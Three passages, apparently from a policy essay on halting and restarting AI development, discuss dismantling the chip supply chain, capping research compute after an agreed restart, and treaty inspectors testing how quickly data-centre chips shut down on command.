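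Companies could keep buying chips to serve customers after AI development stops, so Plan S could leave as much compute behind as Plan A. A stricter version would dismantle the supply chain, including advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, and destroy many existing chips. This answers the main objection to Plan S, since a collapse would be less dangerous if nobody could quickly obtain more chips. TSMC needed more than three years to build its first Arizona factory and start large-scale production, even with experienced engineers and working suppliers, and starting again without either would take longer. But this would also harm industries well beyond AI, because phones, cars and medical equipment need chips too, some from the same factories.

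An agreed restart would let both countries keep their hardware but limit how much of it they used for research. If the world's stock of compute had grown a hundredfold since the deal was signed, a research limit of 1 percent would leave developers with no more compute for research than the whole world had for all purposes at signing. The two countries could then raise the limit in small steps and stop if something went wrong. Inspectors would still have to detect AI research disguised as customer work, and a government in a hurry could ignore the limit.

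The two governments could begin with a cap on new chips and raise it only after testing the off switches. In a test, each country would stop its messages to a small data centre without warning, and inspectors from both sides would time how long the chips took to shut down. The governments could also practise getting the necessary approvals. If a test failed, the cap would stay where it was until engineers fixed the problem. Companies would wait longer for new data centres, but the stock of chips would stay small enough that a government might still be willing to destroy it.
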